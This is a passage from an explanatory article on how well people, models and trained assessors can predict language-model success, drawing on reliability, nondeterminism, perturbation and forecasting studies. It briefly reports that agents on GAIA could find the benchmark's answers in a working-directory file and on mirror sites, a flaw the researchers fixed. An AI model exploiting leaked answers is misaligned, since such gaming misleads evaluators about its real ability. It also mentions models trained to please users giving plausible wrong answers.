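| GPT-5.5's confidence after finishing | 0.20 | 0.156 |
| Each task's own success rate | 0.125 | 0.053 |

After finishing a task, GPT-5.5 judged whether it had succeeded only slightly better than a forecaster who knew just its average success rate, and hardly better at all on τ-bench. A forecaster who knew each task's success rate would have done much better before the run than GPT-5.5 did after it. In principle the agent could have beaten both forecasters, because the random draws have already been made once the output exists. Its predecessor, GPT-5.2, did worse still. Figures in Princeton's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* imply a Brier score of about 0.31 (lower is better), while stating its average success rate every time would have scored 0.24.

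Nobody knows the true success rate of a new task, so the bottom row is a limit for advance forecasts, not a result anyone has achieved. The τ-bench figures are rough because there are only 26 tasks, so a single task moves the average by almost 4 percentage points.

### Rewording the request

For each task, Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton had GPT-4o write five paraphrases of the instructions. They divided an agent's accuracy on the paraphrases by its accuracy on the originals and capped the result at 1. On GAIA, the scores range from 0.66 to 1.00, so the worst-affected agent lost about a third of its accuracy. On τ-bench, most of the leading models lost little. The researchers attribute the difference to the structure of the tasks. A reworded refund request still leads to one of a few valid actions, but a reworded research question can lead the agent to run a different web search, and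 the later steps build on what it finds.

They also made tools fail at random 20% of the time and changed the format of the data that tools returned. Most agents coped well with both. A change of phrasing affected many agents more than a broken tool did, which a user might not expect.

The paraphrase score is of limited use for predicting individual results because it compares two averages. If an agent fails some tasks after rewording that it used to solve, but solves an equal number that it used to fail, the score is still 1. A forecaster who relied on the original results would be wrong about both groups.

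Over 24 months of releases, accuracy rose steadily on both benchmarks. The study's overall reliability score, which combines consistency, robustness and the agents' Brier scores, rose only a little, and hardly at all on GAIA. This is evidence that run-to-run variation doesn't necessarily disappear as models improve. The study used two benchmarks and one piece of agent software for each, so other software might give different results. The team fixed a more serious problem before publishing its final figures. Agents could find GAIA's answers in a file in their working directory and on websites that host copies of the benchmark.

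### Why outputs differ at temperature zero

Two runs at temperature zero can differ in practice, even though decoding is greedy and involves no random draw. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, explains why.

Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the result of a long sum depends on the order of the additions. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. Thinking Machines Lab repeated the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a graphics chip, and the results were identical down to the last digit. This counts against many engineers' assumption that the order changes because the parallel parts of a chip finish at unpredictable times.

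Other users' requests can change the last digits of a token's score. A server processes requests from many users together in a batch, and the software splits up its sums differently for batches of different sizes. The batch size depends on how busy the server is, which no user can see.

A tiny change in the tokens' probabilities usually makes no difference to the output, because the most probable token is well ahead of the others. But if two tokens are almost tied, a tiny change can reverse their order. The model then continues from a different token, and the rest of the text can change completely.

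Thinking Machines Lab gave Qwen3-235B, a large open model from Alibaba, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and generated 1,000 tokens each time. The 1,000 outputs included 80 different texts, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All the outputs had the same first 102 tokens, up to the statement that Feynman was born on May 11, 1918. Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City".

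Someone trying to predict the full text would therefore have been right at most 7.8% of the time, even if they knew exactly how often each version appears, but they could have predicted the first 102 tokens with near certainty.

This kind of noise can be removed, but doing so slows the model down. When the lab switched to routines that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, the job took 42 seconds instead of 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports a smaller average slowdown of about 34% for SGLang, a program for running models on servers. SGLang also lets users set a seed for each request, so they can repeat a run exactly even at higher temperatures.

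If a model is deterministic, a user who has run a prompt once knows what the same prompt will give next time, but may have no idea what a new prompt will give. If the model fails three tasks in ten, a forecaster still has to work out which three. This source of variation also doesn't account for everything in the Princeton study, where the reasoning models sampled their tokens at random and the agents on GAIA had to deal with web content that could change between runs.

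### Predicting one token at a time

Speculative decoding, a technique for generating text faster, gives a measure of how well a small model can predict a large one. The small model drafts the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in a single pass. The large model can compute its probabilities for every position in parallel because the draft already contains the text that comes before each one.

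The software then goes through the draft in order. Suppose the large model gives a drafted token x the probability p(x), and the small model gave it q(x). The software accepts the token with probability min(1, p(x)/q(x)). At the first rejection it throws away the rest of the draft and draws a replacement from the tokens to which the small model gave too little probability, in proportion to p(x) − q(x). The overall chance of accepting a token is

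Σ_x min(p(x), q(x)).

Suppose the large model gives tokens A, B and C probabilities p = (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), and the small model gives them q = (0.5, 0.4, 0.1). When the small model drafts A or C, the software always accepts it, because the large model gives that token at least as high a probability. The software accepts half of the drafted Bs, because the small model gives B twice the probability that the large model does. The probability of accepting a drafted token is therefore 0.5 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.8.

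In the other 20% of cases, the replacement is always A, the only token that the draft model gives a lower probability than the large model does. The final probabilities are therefore 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7 for A, 0.2 for B and 0.1 for C. These are exactly the large model's probabilities, so the method saves time without changing the distribution of the output.

The acceptance rate equals 1 minus the distance between the two models' distributions, the same kind of distance as in He and colleagues' theorem about imitated traces. It reflects how accurately the small model estimates the large one's probabilities, but leaves out the noise in sampling from them. Suppose a story needs a name for a character, and both models give each of 1,000 names a probability of 0.001. The acceptance rate is 100% because the probabilities match, but a guess at the name will be wrong 999 times in 1,000 on average. When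 a line of code needs a closing bracket, both models may put nearly all their probability on it, so the small model's error and the noise are both small.

A high acceptance rate is also weak evidence that a long text can be predicted. If the rate is 0.8 at every position and the positions are independent, a draft of four tokens is accepted in full 41% of the time. At that rate, the large model adds an average of about 3.4 tokens per pass instead of one. But a draft of 100 tokens would be accepted in full only about twice in ten billion attempts. Speculative decoding works well because the large model corrects each mistake before the small one continues drafting, whereas someone forecasting a whole text gets no such corrections.

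### The number of dependent steps

If a task has many steps and each has to be right, small error rates compound. If a model has a 99% chance of getting each step right and its errors are independent, its chance of getting 100 steps right is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. The table shows the chance of success and the resulting noise for tasks of different lengths, for models that are right on 99% and 99.9% of steps.

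| Steps | Success at 99% | Noise at 99% | Success at 99.9% | Noise at 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90.4% | 0.086 | 99.0% | 0.010 |
| 69 | 50.0% | 0.250 | 93.3% | 0.062 |
| 100 | 36.6% | 0.232 | 90.5% | 0.086 |
| 300 | 4.9% | 0.047 | 74.1% | 0.192 |

The weaker model's outcome is easiest to predict on short tasks, where it usually succeeds, and on very long ones, where it nearly always fails. It is hardest to predict at around 69 steps. The stronger model does better at every length, but its outcome on a 300-step task is harder to predict than the weaker model's, because it has a 74% chance of success while the weaker model almost certainly fails. Improving a model can therefore make it less predictable on tasks near the limit of its ability.

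The experiments by He and colleagues with lists of rearrangements are close to a controlled test, because the lists differ only in length. Qwen3-32B scored 62% on lists with four rotations. If every rotation carried the same independent risk of error, it would have scored 0.62², or 38%, on lists with eight. It scored 29%, so the risk per rotation seems to grow with the length of the list. Their specially trained small transformers made no such errors, so length makes a task unpredictable only for a model that sometimes gets the steps wrong.

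Errors in longer assignments are often not independent. An agent that tests its code as it goes can find and fix a mistake, so it may do better than the formula suggests. It may also misread the request at the start and get every later step wrong.

GAIA divides its questions into three levels of difficulty, and harder questions usually need more steps. Rabanser and colleagues had thought that consistency might be lowest at the middle level, as the table would suggest, but for most models it rose or fell steadily with difficulty. This could happen if a model's success rates at all three levels are mostly on the same side of 50%. A weak model would then become more consistent on harder questions because it fails nearly all of them, and a strong one would become less consistent because it starts to fail some. The levels also differ in ways other than the number of steps, so comparing them can't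 isolate the effect of adding steps.

### The range of possible answers

A yes-or-no question has two possible answers, the A₅ problem has 60, and a request for an essay has more than anyone could list. A forecaster is more likely to predict the model's answer when there are fewer possibilities, but having fewer can also make it harder to predict whether that answer will be right.

Multiple-choice options can raise a model's score while making its results on individual questions less predictable. Suppose a model knows the answers to half of a set of questions and guesses at random on the rest. If it has to write out each answer and a random guess is never right, it gets the same half right every time, so its results have no variance. If each question comes with four options, it gets a quarter of its guesses right on average. Its expected score rises from 50% to 62.5%, but the variance is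 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.19 on each guessed question, or an average of 0.09 per question over the whole set.

For an agent, the range that matters includes the actions it can take as well as its final answer. GPT-5.5's outcome consistency fits this: it was 0.60 on GAIA, which offers the open web, and 0.83 on τ-bench, which offers a fixed set of tools. But the benchmarks are different, and Rabanser and colleagues note that differences in difficulty or evaluation procedure could also explain why reliability improved more on τ-bench. A more controlled test would give an agent the same tasks with a wide and a narrow choice of tools.

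A large range of possible outputs need not make it hard to predict whether the output will be acceptable if most of them are, as with the sorting function. The outcome is uncertain only if the model gives substantial probability to both acceptable and unacceptable answers.

### Familiar problems in a new form

A model's results also depend on how closely a problem resembles the problems in its training data. In *An Investigation of Robustness of LLMs in Mathematical Reasoning*, Hao, Zhai and Wan (2025) produced five new versions of each of 1,051 problems from the Putnam Competition, a mathematics contest for North American university students. They then tested 18 models on the new versions.

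Four of the versions only rename the variables, using descriptive words, unrelated nouns, misleading terms or meaningless strings of letters. In one problem about the shape of a buoy, for example, the misleading version calls the volume "surfacearea". The mathematics does not change, so a perfect solver would do equally well on all of them. This is a stricter test than paraphrasing, which may slightly change the meaning.

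In the fifth version, which the paper calls a kernel rewrite, the setting and the answer change but the plan of the proof stays the same. The original buoy has a cylinder and two equal cones, and the solver has to find the best ratio of height to radius. The rewritten buoy has only one cone, but the solver still has to write down the surface area and volume, eliminate one variable, differentiate and check the endpoints.

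Renaming cost little on average. Descriptive names made no clear difference, and the other three kinds lowered accuracy by a few percentage points. Changing the setting cost much more:

| Model | Original problems | Changed setting | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.4% | 63.5% | 14.9 |
| Grok 4 | 60.1% | 45.5% | 14.6 |
| o3 | 51.5% | 38.6% | 12.9 |

These models are from 2025, and newer ones are much stronger at mathematics. But Hao and colleagues found no sign that the difference shrinks as models improve. The five best models they tested still lost 10 to 12 points more from a change of setting than from an average renaming.

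They interpret this as difficulty carrying a plan over to a new setting. That may be right, but a changed problem can also be harder in itself. The original buoy problem has a neat answer, two-fifths of the square root of 5, while the answer to the rewritten one is a root of a cubic equation, about 1.552. The rewritten problems are therefore not strictly equivalent to the originals, and some of the drop may come from messier algebra.

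Results on individual problems also change more than the averages show. Hao and colleagues took the problems that each model had solved in their original form and measured what share it missed in the new form. The median across models was 70% for a change of setting and 40% for renaming. Average accuracy hardly falls with renaming, which suggests that the models also solved renamed problems that they had failed before.

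Some of this must be noise, because the models attempted each version only once, and a model with a 50% chance of solving a problem will often solve it once and fail the next time. Running the original problems twice would show how many of the changes in outcome come from renaming. Either way, a single success on a problem is a poor basis for predicting success on a renamed copy, let alone on one with a new setting.

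Hao and colleagues also tried to correct the failed attempts by supplying the beginning of an expert solution. This helped with renamed problems, where the model succeeded only with the expert opening in 90 cases and only without it in 28. The opening of the model's own earlier correct solution, with the new names filled in, gave no clear benefit. For problems with a changed setting, even the expert opening made no statistically significant difference. At least for renamed problems, then, the outcome depends partly on how the solution starts, which a forecaster with only the prompt cannot see.

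### Predicting the theme but not the words

Open-ended writing is the hardest kind of output to predict word for word, but its content can be quite predictable. All of the 1,000 texts about Feynman gave the same date of birth. They first diverged on his birthplace, which some gave as Queens and others as New York City, but both are correct because Queens is part of New York City. A forecaster who predicted that the text would give his date and place of birth would have been right every time.

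Different models may also give similar answers to the same request. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) argues that the similarity is striking and threatens human creativity in the long term. In its best-known example, the paper describes models' responses to the prompt "Write a metaphor involving time" as falling into just two clusters.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, reexamined those responses by plotting them, applying clustering methods and having a language model label what each response compares time to. None of these analyses supported the description of two clusters. They also criticize the original paper for measuring similarity against responses to unrelated prompts, because two metaphors about time will be more alike than a metaphor about time and a recipe for soup. In their analysis, much of the similarity the original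 paper had measured arose because the texts were answers to the same prompt, though some extra similarity remained.

This criticism matters a great deal for claims about creativity, but less for forecasting. A forecaster knows the prompt, so she can use any similarity that comes from it. She can be nearly certain that the response will be a metaphor about time, but much less sure whether it will compare time to a river or a thief, and even less sure of the exact sentence. The disputed part of the evidence matters for predicting the comparison, because a strong tendency to choose the same one would make it easy to guess.

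How much a model's answers vary also depends on the prompt. *Artificial Hivemind* concludes that developers need to change how they train models to get more diverse answers. Schaeffer and colleagues found that changing the prompt reliably increased the measured diversity of responses, with no further training. They leave open whether models are as homogeneous as *Artificial Hivemind* claims.

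## People as forecasters of model answers

Most people who give work to a language model don't know its success rate on the task. They forecast from how hard the task seems to them and from the answers they have already seen.

### A forecasting game from 2023

*A GPT-4 Capability Forecasting Challenge* (Carlini, 2023), a game posted on Carlini's website in August 2023, tested how well visitors could forecast the abilities of OpenAI's GPT-4. Players read a question, such as one asking for the capital of France, and entered the probability that GPT-4 would answer it correctly. The game scored them by log loss, so a player who entered 0.5 every time would get 0.69.

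Most players probably did worse than that. One player's results page on Carlini's site lists the average loss of all the other players on each of 28 questions. On 26 of them, that average was above 0.69, which is the loss from entering 0.5. The exceptions were the capital of France and an integration problem. The average over all 28 questions was 1.40, about twice the loss from entering 0.5 every time.

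Players can have a loss that high and still have some idea of what GPT-4 could do. The page's owner put more than 50% on the correct outcome for 15 of the 28 questions, slightly better than chance, but had an average loss of 1.23. This player was practically certain on 13 questions, and was right on ten and wrong on three. The ten correct predictions added 0.001 each to the total loss and the three wrong ones added 6.9 each, so three mistakes made up 60% of the total. If the player had been 77% confident on those 13 questions, which matches ten right out of 13, the average loss would have been 0.74. People can therefore be a little better than chance at predicting which questions a model will get right and, through overconfidence, still score worse than someone who always answers 50%.

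The players chose to take part, so they aren't a fair sample of GPT-4's users. Carlini also invited visitors to send in questions that reveal surprising strengths or weaknesses. If he chose his own 28 questions the same way, they were harder to forecast than everyday requests. He warns that current models probably behave very differently from GPT-4 at its launch, so the individual answers are now of historical interest. But the overconfidence was the players', so it may persist with newer models.

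### From one answer to the next

Users can also learn from experience with a model. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied how people get from one answer to an expectation about another, a step they call the human generalization function. Let f be the model, x′ a question whose answer a person has seen, and x a new question. The function b(x | x′, f) is the probability she gives to f answering x correctly, now that she has seen its response to x′. If her earlier belief was b(x | f), the response has changed it by

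Δ(x | x′, f) = b(x | x′, f) − b(x | f).

Vafa and colleagues collected 18,972 such judgements through Prolific, a website that recruits paid research participants. Respondents estimated how likely an unnamed model was to answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and revised their estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks in two benchmarks. One contains exam questions in subjects from law to physics, and the other contains puzzles chosen because language models had done poorly on them.

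For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not change their estimate. The team therefore trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to find pairs that would change people's minds. Given one new pair that changed people's minds and one that didn't, BERT ranked the pair that did higher 81% of the time, compared with 60% for a predictor that knew only whether the first answer was right. This suggests that people generalize in fairly consistent ways. By BERT's estimates, a wrong answer is more likely to change someone's mind than a right one. For example, a right answer to a basic question about colour hardly affects whether people expect the model to answer a difficult chemistry question correctly, but a wrong answer lowers that expectation.

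These habits would work well for judging a person, but they can fail with a model. Some respondents saw Llama-2 70B, a 2023 model from Meta, work out who was playing which position after a series of swaps in a football team. They became more confident that it would solve a second, almost identical puzzle, which it got wrong.

### When a better model does worse

Such mistakes matter because people decide which questions a model gets. Let t(x, f(x)) be 1 if the model answers x correctly and 0 if it doesn't. A benchmark measures Σ_x p(x) t(x, f(x)), where p(x) is a fixed mix of questions. In use, the accuracy is

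Σ_x h(x | f) t(x, f(x)),

where h(x | f) is the mix that people choose to give this particular model.

Vafa and colleagues prove that a better model can be less accurate in use. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, while another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. A user correctly concludes that the weaker model is good only for arithmetic. She sees the stronger model solve a multivariable problem and assumes it can do all of mathematics. If she gives the stronger model 100 questions of each of the three kinds, it gets 67% right, while the weaker model, which she gives only arithmetic, gets 100% right.

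That comparison leaves out how much work gets done. The stronger model has given her 200 right answers and 100 wrong ones, while the weaker model has given her 100 right answers. She is worse off with the stronger model only if a wrong answer harms her more than a right one helps her.

The team also tested whether this happens with real models. They compared BERT's estimates of people's beliefs with the results of eight models, including GPT-4, the strongest. The score for each question is yb + α(1 − y)(1 − b), where y is 1 if the model was right and 0 if it was wrong, b is the estimated belief that it would be right, and α is the weight on wrong answers. They averaged the scores and rescaled the result to lie between 0 and 1. A larger α represents a more cautious user. GPT-4 had the best score of the eight (0.569) for a user who hands over any question with a better than 50% chance of success,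 but the worst (0.379) for a user who requires a 99% chance.

The evidence for that reversal is weak, because at 99% all eight scores lie between 0.379 and 0.392. With so much weight on wrong answers, the score is almost entirely the average doubt people had about questions the model failed. People gave every model a little over a 60% chance of answering those questions correctly, and their estimates differed by only one or two percentage points between models. BERT also estimated people's beliefs from a single earlier answer, whereas most users see many. The result is better evidence that people expected too much of all the models than that GPT-4 misled them most.

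### Easy for people, easy for models?

If people can't infer much from one answer, they might make better predictions by asking how hard a question would be for them. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, tested whether human difficulty ratings predict a model's errors. They used 32 models: ten from OpenAI's GPT series, ten of Meta's LLaMA models and twelve from BLOOM, an open scientific project. The newest, which included GPT-4 and Llama 2, came out in 2023.

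The models added numbers, unscrambled anagrams, named the largest city within a given distance of another city, answered science questions and carried out practical tasks such as shortening a conference schedule. They attempted every item with 15 different wordings of the instructions. The team used a survey of mostly non-expert participants to estimate the percentage of ordinary people who would be expected to fail each item. The estimate is 18% for unscrambling "efe", 50% for "ngiotuq" (quoting) and 97% for one 16-letter anagram.

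Every model got fewer items right as the items became harder for people, and the correlations were high except for the BLOOM models on addition. Someone who knows nothing about a model can therefore get some idea of which requests it may get wrong by considering how hard people would find them.

Someone forecasting a model's answers could not assume that it would get easy requests right. Zhou and colleagues looked for a level of difficulty below which a model never failed, and mostly found none. No LLaMA model reached 60% accuracy on the easiest items. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on medium and hard items, with no clear gain on easy ones. It came close to such a level in science, where its results were almost perfect up to medium difficulty. Small changes of wording could matter even for simple sums. A model able to add 50-digit numbers might fail at "Add 3913 and 92" but succeed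 at "3913 + 92 =".

Difficulty predicts errors well, even though models still fail some easy items. Suppose a model's success rate falls steadily from 80% on the easiest items to 10% on the hardest. The success rate then correlates very strongly with difficulty, but the model still fails one in five of the easiest items. A forecast of 0.8 for those items would be well calibrated. A user who treats success on them as certain makes the same mistake as the player in Carlini's game.

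All 32 models date from 2020 to 2023. Zhou and colleagues left out systems that use external tools or sophisticated reasoning techniques, and accept that these may behave differently. In an accompanying document, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues give dozens of examples of similar failures by four models from 2024 (o1-preview, o1-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B). The examples show that these models still made such mistakes, but not how often.

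Error rates from 2023 are not a reliable guide to the models of 2025 and 2026, which are far more capable. The Princeton reliability study found that even recent agents often succeed at a task on one run and fail at it on another. But it didn't compare their results with human ratings of difficulty, so it doesn't show whether there is a range of easy tasks on which these models almost never fail.

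### Accepting wrong answers

A user can tolerate failures on easy questions if she notices them. In a second survey, Zhou and colleagues showed participants the models' answers and asked them to mark each one as correct, incorrect or evasive, or to say they were unsure. The dangerous error is accepting a wrong answer, and participants did this rarely enough for safe use only on easy additions and on a wider range of anagrams. Both are easy to check, since the reader of an anagram only has to compare the letters.

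The paper plots this error against difficulty but gives no overall percentage in its text. According to the news site Futurism, participants misjudged between 10% and 40% of the answers. That range does not separate wrong answers they accepted from right ones they rejected.

Participants could recognise the harder questions, but they did not reject more of the answers to them, even though more of those answers were wrong. Ignoring difficulty leads readers to accept more wrong answers. In an invented example, a reader accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, however hard the question is. The table shows the results for 100 answers to easy questions, of which 90 are right, and 100 answers to hard questions, of which 30 are right.

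| | Easy questions | Hard questions |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 81 | 27 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 3 | 21 |
| Share of accepted answers that are wrong | 4% | 44% |

She checks answers equally carefully in both cases, yet nearly half of those she accepts on hard questions are wrong. If she had forecast the model's chance of success before reading, she would have known to demand more evidence on the hard questions. An advance prediction can therefore make a later evaluation more accurate, if the evaluator uses it.

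Changes in how developers trained the models made checking harder. Early models often produced text that was not an answer, which anyone can see. Later models, trained to follow instructions and please users, nearly always gave a plausible answer, and more of these answers were wrong. The models also did not become much more likely to decline as questions got harder, so a confident reply was not evidence that they could handle the question.

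### Forecasting a chatbot's character

Many people now write their own system prompt, the instructions a chatbot receives before a conversation to shape its behaviour. They must predict how the chatbot will generally behave rather than how it will answer a particular question. In *Neural Transparency*, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025) asked 80 people to write a system prompt for a chatbot that gives emotional support. Before chatting with it, each person predicted where it would fall on eight scales, such as empathetic to unempathetic and honest to sycophantic (inclined to flatter and agree). The chatbot ran on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small model from Meta.

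Karny and colleagues compared these predictions with scores they calculated from the model's activations. For each scale, they had the model write responses under contrasting instructions, such as to be compassionate or to be detached. The difference between the average activations under the two instructions gave them a direction for the trait. The score measures how far the activations at the end of a participant's system prompt point in that direction.

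The two ends of the eight scales make 16 traits. The team could analyse 15 of them, because no chatbot scored as toxic. Predictions correlated with the scores on all 15. The correlation for empathy was 0.68, so chatbots that were predicted to be more empathetic tended to score higher on it.

The chatbots' creators were less accurate about how strong each trait would be, and their predictions were off on average for 11 of the 15 traits. The chatbots scored as less empathetic, encouraging, honest and factual than their creators expected, and as more sycophantic. Karny and colleagues call this an optimism bias. But the creators' largest error was greatly underestimating how serious their chatbots would be, which had little to do with optimism. They also slightly underestimated how respectful the chatbots would be.

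Those 11 errors are not independent. Honest and sycophantic are opposite ends of one scale, as are funny and serious, and casual and formal, so a single misjudgement can count twice. The size of the bias also depends on how the team converted participants' 0-to-10 ratings and the activation scores to a common scale. The team acknowledges that this conversion may have made the predictions look more extreme than they were. The correlations are less sensitive to this problem.

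More importantly, the activation scores are themselves predictions of the chatbot's behaviour, and nobody rated the replies that participants received. The team tested the scores on system prompts written to express a trait at five levels. These levels explained at least 73% of the variation in the scores for empathy, but only about 56% for sycophancy and 34% for hallucination (making things up). So a participant who disagreed with the sycophancy score may sometimes have been right about the chatbot.

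About half the participants saw a chart of the scores before chatting. They found it helpful, but afterwards they were no more confident than the others that they could predict unintended behaviour, and both groups ended up with similar chatbots. Those who saw the chart reported more trust in the chatbot, 5.6 against 5.1 on a seven-point scale. But the increase in trust during the session did not differ significantly between the groups, so the chart may not have caused the difference.

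### When people predict well

Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026) argue in *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms* that people can accurately forecast a complicated algorithm when it is available, compact and aligned. An algorithm is available if the idea behind it comes readily to mind, compact if a person can grasp it as one concept, and aligned if a person who applies that concept gets the same results as the algorithm.

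They tested this with 1,250 participants and 25 algorithms for ranking political posts in a social media feed. Each participant saw a feed that one algorithm had ranked, with no explanation of how it worked. After some practice with feedback, the participant predicted which of two new posts the algorithm would rank higher. Some of the algorithms were:

| Ranking by | Available | Compact | Aligned |
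|---|---|---|---|
| Number of likes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Quality of writing, as scored by GPT-4o | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Commas as a share of all punctuation | No | Yes | Yes |
| Good writing or bad writing, depending on the number of likes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Number of likes, with random noise added | Yes | Yes | No |

Participants correctly predicted algorithms that met all three conditions 85% of the time and the others 54% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. They were right 79.6% of the time about the least predictable algorithm in the first group and 61.6% of the time about the most predictable in the second. Computational complexity made little difference. Participants did well when the large language model GPT-4o scored the posts for quality, and badly when a short program counted commas.

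Most errors came from failing to find the rule. The few participants whose description matched the algorithm completely were right 97.5% of the time. Some others did well with a wrong theory, because posts with many likes also tend to have many views and reposts.

The three conditions are less informative than they may seem. Alignment means that a person applies the concept as the algorithm does, which nearly amounts to being able to predict it. Random noise makes perfect prediction impossible for anyone. The researchers also decided which algorithms met which conditions, though they registered their plan in advance. The most informative comparisons are those with rankings such as the one by commas, which participants could easily have predicted if they had thought of it.

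The task was also much simpler than forecasting a language model's output. Participants chose between two posts and did not have to predict any text, even when GPT-4o supplied the scores. Popowski and colleagues suggest, however, that people could predict a language model that sorts posts into political and non-political. People can make such forecasts by asking themselves what they would do.

That method can't predict a model's mistakes, because a mistake is a case where the model does something she wouldn't. To forecast errors, she needs a separate idea of where they occur that is simple enough to hold in mind, such as "it fails at long sums." The model that can do multivariable but not single-variable calculus fails in a pattern few people would think of, and scattered failures on easy questions may have no pattern anyone could learn.

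### Long practice with one model

None of these experiments measured how well people can forecast a model they have worked with daily for months. Carlini's players may have included such people, but the published averages don't separate them from beginners. Vafa and colleagues showed respondents one answer from an unnamed model. Zhou and colleagues' participants rated the difficulty of questions and did not predict whether a model would succeed. The people who designed chatbots made their predictions before the first message. Popowski and colleagues' participants spent about 20 minutes on the whole study.

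People may get better at predicting a model's answers with practice. Popowski and colleagues cite a classic study in which chess experts, after a brief look at a board, could reconstruct it better than novices because they saw familiar groups of pieces. A programmer who has seen a model mishandle time zones ten times may likewise recognize a pattern and know when to expect the next failure. She also learns from tasks she cares about, whereas participants in an experiment all get the same questions.

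Users can also learn the wrong lessons from practice. If they accept wrong answers as readily as the participants in Zhou and colleagues' second survey did, they will remember some failures as successes and become more confident than they should be. They get no feedback on tasks they never give the model, so an unjustified doubt about those tasks can last indefinitely. When the provider replaces the model, part of what they have learned may no longer hold.

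In a direct test, experienced users would write down a probability before each request for several months, while the model stayed the same. Newcomers would make forecasts for the same requests, and independent experts would check the outputs so that the users' errors of judgement did not affect the scores. Researchers would also need to run each request many times to separate random variation in the outputs from what the experienced users had still not learned.

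## Predictors trained on a model's past results

An assessor forecasts a language model's success without seeing its output. It can learn from many thousands of the model's results that a verifier has already checked, while someone who has used the model for months may remember a few hundred.

### Building an assessor

Building an assessor takes four steps:

1. Run the model on a large set of prompts and have a verifier label each output as a pass or a failure.
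2. Describe each prompt by features, which are numbers such as its length, how often it contains certain words, or how much knowledge it calls for.
3. Train a classifier, a program that learns which features go with passes and which with failures, and that outputs a probability.
4. Test the classifier on prompts that were not in its training set.

Logistic regression is one of the simplest classifiers. It multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results to get a score s, and converts the score into a probability, 1/(1 + e^(−s)). Suppose a programmer has kept the test results for 2,000 requests to one model. Training on them gives her a rule (the numbers are invented): start at 3, subtract 0.5 for each condition in the request, and subtract 1 if the request involves dates. A request with two conditions and no dates scores 2, so its forecast chance of passing is 0.88. A request with four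 conditions that also involves dates scores 0, so its forecast is 0.5.

The classifier learns to predict whether an output will pass the verifier. If the programmer's tests never catch time zone mistakes, her classifier will predict success on requests where the model makes them.

The result of the fourth step depends on where the test prompts come from. An in-distribution test uses prompts drawn at random from the same collection as the training prompts. An out-of-distribution test uses prompts from tasks or benchmarks absent from training, which is closer to a user giving the model a new kind of work.

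An assessor usually predicts the results of only one version of one model, so a new version needs new labels. Pacchiardi and colleagues cite earlier work on assessors that reduce the number of prompts each new model must answer by sharing information across many models.

### Rejecting prompts in advance

A user can act on the forecasts by giving the model only the prompts above some threshold and handling the rest another way. An accuracy-rejection curve plots the model's accuracy on the accepted prompts against the share of prompts rejected. The programmer's five forecasts for sorting functions were 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.2, and the functions marked 0.7 and 0.2 failed. Her curve has these points:

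| Lowest forecast accepted | Share rejected | Accuracy on accepted requests |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0% | 60% |
| 0.4 | 20% | 75% |
| 0.7 | 40% | 67% |
| 0.8 | 60% | 100% |
| 0.9 | 80% | 100% |

Accuracy falls between the second and third rows because she rejects a request that would have passed. The predictably valid region is the largest share of requests she can accept while keeping errors within a chosen tolerance. If she tolerates errors in 20% of the requests she accepts, she can accept 40% of all requests, and if she tolerates 30%, she can accept 80%.

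PredictaBoard, Pacchiardi and colleagues' benchmark for assessors, uses this region to score pairs of a model and an assessor. Scoring assessors alone would favour useless models, because a model that always fails is perfectly predictable.

The paper illustrates the scoring with two systems. One is right 66% of the time, and its assessor has a Brier score of 0.132. The other is right 50% of the time, but its assessor has a Brier score of 0.029, which means it separates successes from failures almost perfectly. The less accurate system scores higher at error tolerances of 1%, 5% and 10%. Pacchiardi and colleagues make the same point with self-driving cars. If a car always detects pedestrians by day but often misses them at night, the driver knows when to take over. A car that fails less often but at random is more dangerous.

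The stronger system is still the better choice for some users. A user who can tolerate errors in 34% of answers can give it every prompt. At that tolerance, the weaker system could take at most 76% of the prompts, even with perfect forecasts, because it answers only 50 of every 100 correctly.

### What PredictaBoard found

Pacchiardi and colleagues trained their assessors on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, many with ten options. They had the individual results of 41 models, including three versions of GPT-4o, on 11,383 of these questions. For the out-of-distribution test, they used 38 of the models and 5,761 questions from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks.

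All the assessors worked from the wording of the question. The team converted the wording into numbers in four ways, from counts of short word sequences to embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings. Combining each method with three classifiers produced 492 model-assessor pairs.

Most of these assessors were only slightly better or worse than guessing, even on unseen questions from MMLU-Pro. A few reached an AUROC of about 0.7. On the rescaled Brier score, where a perfect forecaster scores 1, the best reached about 0.15.

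The predictably valid region was fairly large at an error tolerance of 20%, but the best model was right 75% of the time without an assessor, so its assessor added little. The region shrank sharply at a tolerance of 10% and almost vanished for every pair below 5%. Results on BIG-Bench Hard were worse, and different pairs did best. An assessor that does well on one benchmark may therefore be a poor choice for another.

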